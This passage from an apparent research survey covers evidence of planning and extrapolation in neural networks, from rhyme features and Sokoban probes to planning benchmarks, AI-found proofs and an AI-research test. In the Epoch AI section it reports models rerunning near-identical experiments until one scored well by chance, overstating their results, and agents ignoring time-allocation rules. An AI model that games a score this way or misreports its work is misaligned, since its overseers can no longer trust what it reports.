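A network given a long history of positions represented the ellipse, much as Kepler would have done, while a network given only two positions represented the force, as in Newton's account. The Keplerian network predicted orbits better. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian network would work in radically different situations, but they did not test this. Their evidence also comes from linear probes, and their simulations are simpler than the originals, with one planet and the same sun every time.

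The Keplerian network has structure, because an ellipse is a real feature of an orbit, and that structure works as long as orbits are ellipses. A test with a second star, for example, would distinguish the two networks, whereas more ordinary orbits would only favour the Keplerian one.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

A planner can use a map or a law, but having one is not the same as planning. The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from rhyming verse. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *What's the plan?* (2026) describes their work as the first study of implicit planning in poetry generation.

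Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns of activation that often have a recognisable meaning. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line leading to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in that word 70% of the time.

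This is latent planning even by the falsifiable definition in the first section. But the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model sometimes writes without planning ahead or the method misses some plans.

The rhyming experiments in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" did not test extrapolation. Rhyming couplets are common in English text, so the model was planning within a familiar kind of task. A model can therefore plan without being asked to do anything significantly new. Even if this model had scored poorly on strange verse forms, that wouldn't have shown that it had no plan to end the line with "rabbit".

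Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B then used the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

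Those two models used the last word of the first line instead, and patching that word did change their rhymes. They may still prepare for the rhyme as they write, but they don't use a plan at the line break. From the probe alone, a researcher would have concluded that all three models used the same mechanism.

Ma and Rui traced most of Gemma's effect to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. The main comparison uses only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, so the 63% is rough (their interval is 48% to 78%). The difference between Gemma and the other two is too large for this uncertainty to matter. Ma and Rui, too, studied ordinary couplets and did not test extrapolation.

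### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Researchers have found both a plan and some extrapolation in a network that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 area. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The network is small and recurrent, not a language model, and it learned by trial and error without a built-in model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, which way the player would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the raw picture of the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes seemed to grow from both ends at once and became more accurate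 when the network had extra time before its first move.

Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route. They edited the plan in the network's activations, marking the short route as "never" and pointing the player towards the long one. The player then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of the same size. A similar edit made the network push a box along the long route in 56% to 81% of cases. This is strong evidence that the network uses the plan that the probes detect.

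They also show plans forming in levels unlike those in training, including some with extra boxes and some where walls appear during play. These are individual examples with no success rates, so the study did not measure extrapolation.

Taufeeque and colleagues did measure it in a network of the same design. They confirmed on difficult levels that the network has a plan for the boxes, which predicts pushes 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Editing the plan for a box changed the box's direction in 49% of cases. Their edits to the player's own path worked only 7% of the time, whereas Bush and colleagues had a high success rate. The levels may explain the difference, because Bush and colleagues used simple ones with two workable routes.

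The two teams also disagree about how the network arrives at its plan. Bush and colleagues think the process resembles a search in both directions. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares the value of rival plans, though they have low confidence in this. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) finds that many of the network's channels each represent a tendency to move in one direction.

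The original network can't play larger levels because its last module needs a fixed-size input. The rest of the network works at any size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last module with a simple combination of probes and left the rest unchanged.

| Levels | Solved |
|---|---|
| Within the training size and number of boxes | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

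The new module was a crude replacement, which may be one reason the network solved fewer than half of the levels within the training limits. In corridors that zigzag across a square grid, it succeeded at every size up to 15×15 and failed at every larger size, however much extra time it had. So the plan extends only slightly beyond the size of the training grids.

The original network's planning machinery could solve at least one 13×17 level, and only the output module prevented the network from doing so. A tester who saw only the failure might have concluded that the network had merely memorised tactics for small levels.

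### Comparing structure with extrapolation

Two networks can both have internal structure and still differ in how well they extrapolate. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow a set of objects through a series of shuffles. Some models learned to combine neighbouring shuffles, then combine the results, and so on, so that eight shuffles take three rounds. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the correct order using a less reliable version of the first method. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, and sometimes greatly affected its accuracy on long sequences. This supports the proxy argument, since a difference in behaviour reflected an internal difference, although checking only whether each model had structure would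 not have revealed that difference.

Among the 2026 studies of language models, those by Tong and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring both extrapolation and internal workings in one model. Both teams tested how small transformers extrapolate, but they examined the inside of those models only with a probe or through attention patterns.

The table below includes the networks with usable evidence on both questions. It leaves out the rhyming models, the Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues, and the orbit networks of Liu and colleagues, because nobody reported their success rates on significantly different problems. It also leaves out the Manhattan model trained on random walks, because detours weren't new to it.

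Two of the cells go against the proxy, one because a network passed without the structure and the other because a network failed despite having it, but neither is a clear counterexample. The hybrid lacks a map, but it tracks its position from its moves, which is a modest kind of structure, and it solved fewer than half of the larger grids. The Sokoban network failed because of input size. Two of the three entries in the bottom right cell come from Vafa and colleagues, who judged structure by behaviour, so this cell, which seems to support the proxy best, is weaker evidence than it looks.

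| | Extrapolated | Did not extrapolate |
|---|---|---|
| Structure found | Random-walk model of Baumgartner and colleagues (98.3% of next steps on 5×5 grids); Sokoban network of Taufeeque and colleagues with a new output module (13% of levels larger in both dimensions) | The same Sokoban network with its original output module (unable to process larger levels) |
| Structure not found | Hybrid model of Baumgartner and colleagues (42.2% on 5×5 grids) | Shortest-path model of Baumgartner and colleagues (3.6% of edge-to-edge routes); Manhattan models of Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes (3% to 8% of routes with 10% detours); orbit model of Vafa and colleagues (wrong laws of force) |

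## Testing released models whose training data is unknown

A researcher who trains a small network on 10×10 mazes knows that an 11×11 maze is new to it. Nobody outside Google can know that a maze is new to Gemini, which learned from much of the internet and from data that Google hasn't published. Even Google would have trouble finding every training text that resembles a given maze.

Unknown training data undermines the proxy argument at its weakest point, the pass rate of models without internal structure. In the invented example, 5% of such models passed the extrapolation test, and a pass raised the probability of structure from 0.20 to 0.78. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the training data contained close copies of the test problems, and that any model trained on such copies passes 90% of the time. The pass rate without structure rises to about 31%, and a pass raises the probability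 of structure only to 0.38.

Failures are also ambiguous. If Gemini fails on a 9×9 maze, it may have failed to extrapolate, or it may have failed even though its training covered mazes like it well.

### Making problems that ought to be new

The simplest precaution is to generate fresh problems, such as new mazes. A program that places walls at random will almost never reproduce a published maze, unless the maze is tiny. This rules out recall of that maze, but a fresh maze of a familiar size only tests interpolation. Testers therefore also make the problems larger, hoping to exceed the largest ones in training. They don't know how large those were, and larger problems are harder even for a model that has trained on them.

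Another precaution is to replace the meaningful names in a problem with random strings. The structure stays the same, so a model that works from the structure should do about as well. But the model may recognise the original problem under its new names, in which case the problem isn't new. A lower score is also hard to interpret, because random strings may be awkward to keep track of.

Testers can also use problems written after the model's training ended. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared models on the 2024 and 2025 exams of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam, while the models did worse, which suggests that some of the models had trained on the 2024 problems. But a recent problem isn't necessarily a new kind of problem, since contest questions often resemble earlier ones. Such a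 test also stops being useful for new models trained on more recent text.

A few developers publish their training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models, so anyone can search it for near copies of a test problem. A search can show that a problem isn't new, but it is much less reliable for showing that a problem is new, because it can miss copies in a different form, such as the same maze written in another notation. The result also doesn't apply to closed models trained on other data.

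### Planning tests from PlanBench to 2026

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues developed PlanBench, the best-known early planning test for language models, in 2022 and 2023. It includes Blocksworld, a block-stacking task. Early models did badly on this task and failed almost completely when its terms were renamed.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Five labelled blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, which gives about 250,000 pairs of start and goal, and far fewer if we ignore the labels. A later model could have been trained on a good share of these pairs, so a high PlanBench score today would be weak evidence of extrapolation.

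CogEval, which Ida Momennejad and colleagues published in 2023, tested eight models for cognitive maps, using tasks adapted from experiments on people. The models handled some simple layouts, but on others they used connections that didn't exist or went round in loops. Momennejad and colleagues found no support for the idea that planning had emerged in these models. They chose the tasks partly because the prompts were absent from the training data, but outsiders could not verify this for a closed model such as GPT-4.

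Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model got the formal rules, two worked examples from other domains and one attempt, without tools. A program checked the plans, and any valid plan counted. For comparison, the researchers ran classical planners, which are human-written search programs, for up to 30 minutes per task. They also repeated the test with all the names replaced by random strings.

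| Solver | Tasks solved, of 360 | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Language models went from solving nothing to matching the best general planning programs, so the blanket claim that they can't plan is out of date. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planning program Scorpion Maidu comes mostly from two domains with repetitive plans, Childsnack (44 tasks solved against 23), which is about making sandwiches, and Spanner (45 against 30). Gemini did worse in four of the other six domains, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban (15 against 22).

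Gemini's written reasoning shows that renaming didn't always hide the problem. The model regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile and Transport from their structure alone, but never the other four domains. After renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, we would expect a much larger drop in the domains it didn't recognise. These results are good evidence that it wasn't relying on familiar names, but weaker evidence that the domains were new to it, because a model can use a familiar method without naming the domain it comes from.

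The long plans are the best sign of length scaling. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for Miconic, a domain in which an elevator delivers passengers, and its training data probably contained few plans that long. However, an elevator can serve its passengers one after another, so such a plan may only require repeating a short routine many times, with little lookahead. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This well-known method works for any number of blocks and needs no search.

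These models also wrote long chains of thought, and on the renamed tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about latent planning. With hidden reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 did no better than chance on star graphs more than seven steps deep.

### The same maze as a list and as a grid

The 2026 maze study by Li and colleagues tested four models, mostly small and cheap ones from 2025, on 50 fresh mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9. The table shows their success when the prompt asked for a chain of thought but gave no examples.

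| Model | 5×5, list of connections | 5×5, character grid | 9×9, list of connections | 9×9, character grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

Three of the models did far better with lists, while the format made no clear difference to GPT-5-mini. The advantage of lists also depended on the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked only for the route, Gemini did better with grids, solving 34% of the 5×5 mazes from grids and 8% from lists. Claude's success rate with lists was 0% without a request for a chain of thought and 78% with one. Testing these models with only one prompt and one format could therefore have led to very different conclusions, depending on which were chosen.

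Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on heuristics tied to a particular representation. That may be right, but the scoring makes it hard to tell. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the stored route exactly, although the mazes contained loops and could have several valid routes. The grid scores are also surprisingly similar across four models from different companies, which all solved about 30% of the 5×5 grids and 10% to 14% of the 9×9 ones. A shared cause, such as a subset of easy mazes or the way the study scored grid answers, seems more likely than four separate weaknesses.

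Gemini's fall from 86% on 5×5 mazes to 42% on 9×9 mazes may reflect the difficulty of larger mazes rather than a failure to extrapolate. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, on 8,000 mazes of a single size. The version trained on 5×5 mazes solved 81% at that size and 9% at 9×9. The version trained on 9×9 mazes solved 78% at 5×5 and only 54% at 9×9, so larger mazes are harder even when they are the training size. Comparing the two versions lets us separate difficulty from novelty for T5. We have no such comparison for Gemini, so we don't know how much of its fall would also appear in a model with plenty of 9×9 practice.

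In another test, the models answered four questions about distances in a maze, and the fourth repeated the first. Gemini usually wrote out a complete breadth-first search both times, while Claude tended to refer to its earlier analysis. Li and colleagues see recalculating as a sign that a model isn't building up knowledge of the maze, but searching again is also a reliable way to get the right answer. They acknowledge that they have only behavioural evidence and that the models may encode the layout internally without using it consistently.

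Gemini's searches also resemble the maps that Kim and colleagues had to teach models to write by fine-tuning, after finding that o1 and older models could hardly write them from examples. Gemini wrote such searches without any special training by the testers, but outsiders can't find out whether Google had trained it on something similar.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported tests of models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be enlarged step by step. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

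One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, but most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the experiment had confused limits on output with limits on reasoning. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most about 64,000 tokens.

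| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The limit makes 13 disks impossible, but Lawsen concedes that it can't explain a collapse at nine. He suggests that the models ended their answers before reaching it, and cites a replication in which one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, and the study concludes that token limits were not the main constraint.

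Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing puzzle is much stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues still counted it as a failure when a model didn't solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises these unsolvable cases. Their scores should be thrown out. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a case that can be solved in 11 moves.

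Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials for firm figures. This shows that they could state the method. However, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have recalled the program rather than worked out the method.

Occasional slips don't explain the collapse either. Suppose Claude solves five disks 95% of the time and is equally likely to slip on every move. It would then solve nine disks 43% of the time, but it almost never does. More strangely, Claude typically made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disk solution are the complete 10-disk solution. If Claude was aiming for the shortest solution, it went wrong on moves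 it could write correctly when the puzzle was smaller. It must have been doing something different because the puzzle was large, such as abandoning the method or taking a shortcut to a final answer.

When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They reasonably present this as a surprising weakness in following logical steps. It also suggests that the trouble was not in finding a plan, since a model that fails when given the method can't be failing only because it didn't discover the method. Lawsen points out that each move in this puzzle follows from a simple rule, so a long solution needs accuracy more than lookahead. Futuhi and Sturtevant's small planner was accurate enough for 20 disks, which shows that transformers can reach this accuracy.

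Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing, and they suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. They add that nobody can easily say which problem is harder for a model without knowing its training distribution. By the same reasoning, nobody can say whether the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi was extrapolation.

The collapse was real for the models of early 2025, but the evidence doesn't support a general limit on planning. Newer models wrote valid plans of several hundred steps in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. These researchers accepted any valid plan and said so, whereas the Apple team's block-stacking prompt required the fewest moves, which is a much harder problem.

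### Proofs of open problems

If a problem has been open for decades, its solution can't be in the training data. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that AI wrote these proofs, which settled a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Such proofs avoid the main weakness of every test above, because we can establish that the answer is new without searching the training data.

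The conjecture compares two quantities that we can calculate from a square table of numbers. If the rows are $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. Larger tables have many more products, but there is a quick way to calculate the determinant. The proofs show that there is none for the permanent using only additions and multiplications. According to Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of

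$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

operations for a table with $n$ rows, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. A polynomial such as $n^5$ equals $2^{5\log n}$ (with logarithms to base 2), and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of $\log n$.

The methods were at least partly familiar. Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, an existing tool for comparing the difficulty of algebraic problems, and splits the argument into two cases. One relies on the rank of a matrix, and the other on diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book" and says that both companies' proofs seem to combine it with a very nontrivial compression step.

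So the proofs may be recombinations, but that still counts as compositional extrapolation, and they rule out recall of the whole solution. The size of the step is harder to judge. Zhang (张, 2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* ("Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day"), reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

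Another proof seems to contain a new part. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages published in *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026), she says the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the two standard ones. A code here is a way of writing a solution with enough redundancy to check it from a few samples. This counts against the view that models only rearrange existing tools, although her first impression of a very unclear paper is limited evidence about where the idea came from.

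The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the formal proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Checking the proof by computer establishes that it is correct, but can't show how the models found it.

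A system might find such a proof by planning the whole argument in advance, by writing out a long search, or by generating many attempts and keeping whatever passes the checker. In the last case, success depends partly on the checker and the number of attempts. A published proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, and companies are more likely to announce their successes. The proofs therefore show that these systems can reach solutions outside their training data, but not what internal structure, if any, made this possible.

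### Rediscovering an unseen training method

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on a problem that people had already solved but the models had not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to invent a method for improving a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

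Sol's improvement was 15% of SDPO's after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training, and it apparently came from reusing older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their reports.

The follow-up tests make it harder to read this result as purely a failure to extrapolate. By the time Epoch finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. If models fall short even when they know the answer, some of the original failure must come from difficulty carrying out experiments and judging their results, rather than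 from a lack of new ideas. A test that relies on a paper being newer than a model's training data can also go out of date quickly, because the next models may have trained on that paper.

The test involved only one target method, and the researchers who found SDPO were not a random sample. Many capable people could spend the same computing time without finding anything as good, so a fair comparison would need a group of people with the same task and budget.

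Two related experiments had similar results. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect let several models improve a training procedure without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked resembled published ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the same question as an existing study. These agents also failed partly for reasons unrelated to novelty, such as ignoring explicit rules about how to divide their time.

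The mathematical proofs and the Epoch result are compatible. A proof checker shows exactly whether each attempt is correct, while a training experiment is slow and its score depends partly on luck. Models might do better in mathematics because the feedback is better, even if both tasks are equally far from their training data. Researchers could test this by giving the same model equally unfamiliar problems, some with exact feedback and some with noisy feedback. Finding the mechanism would also require access to the model's activations, which only its developer has.
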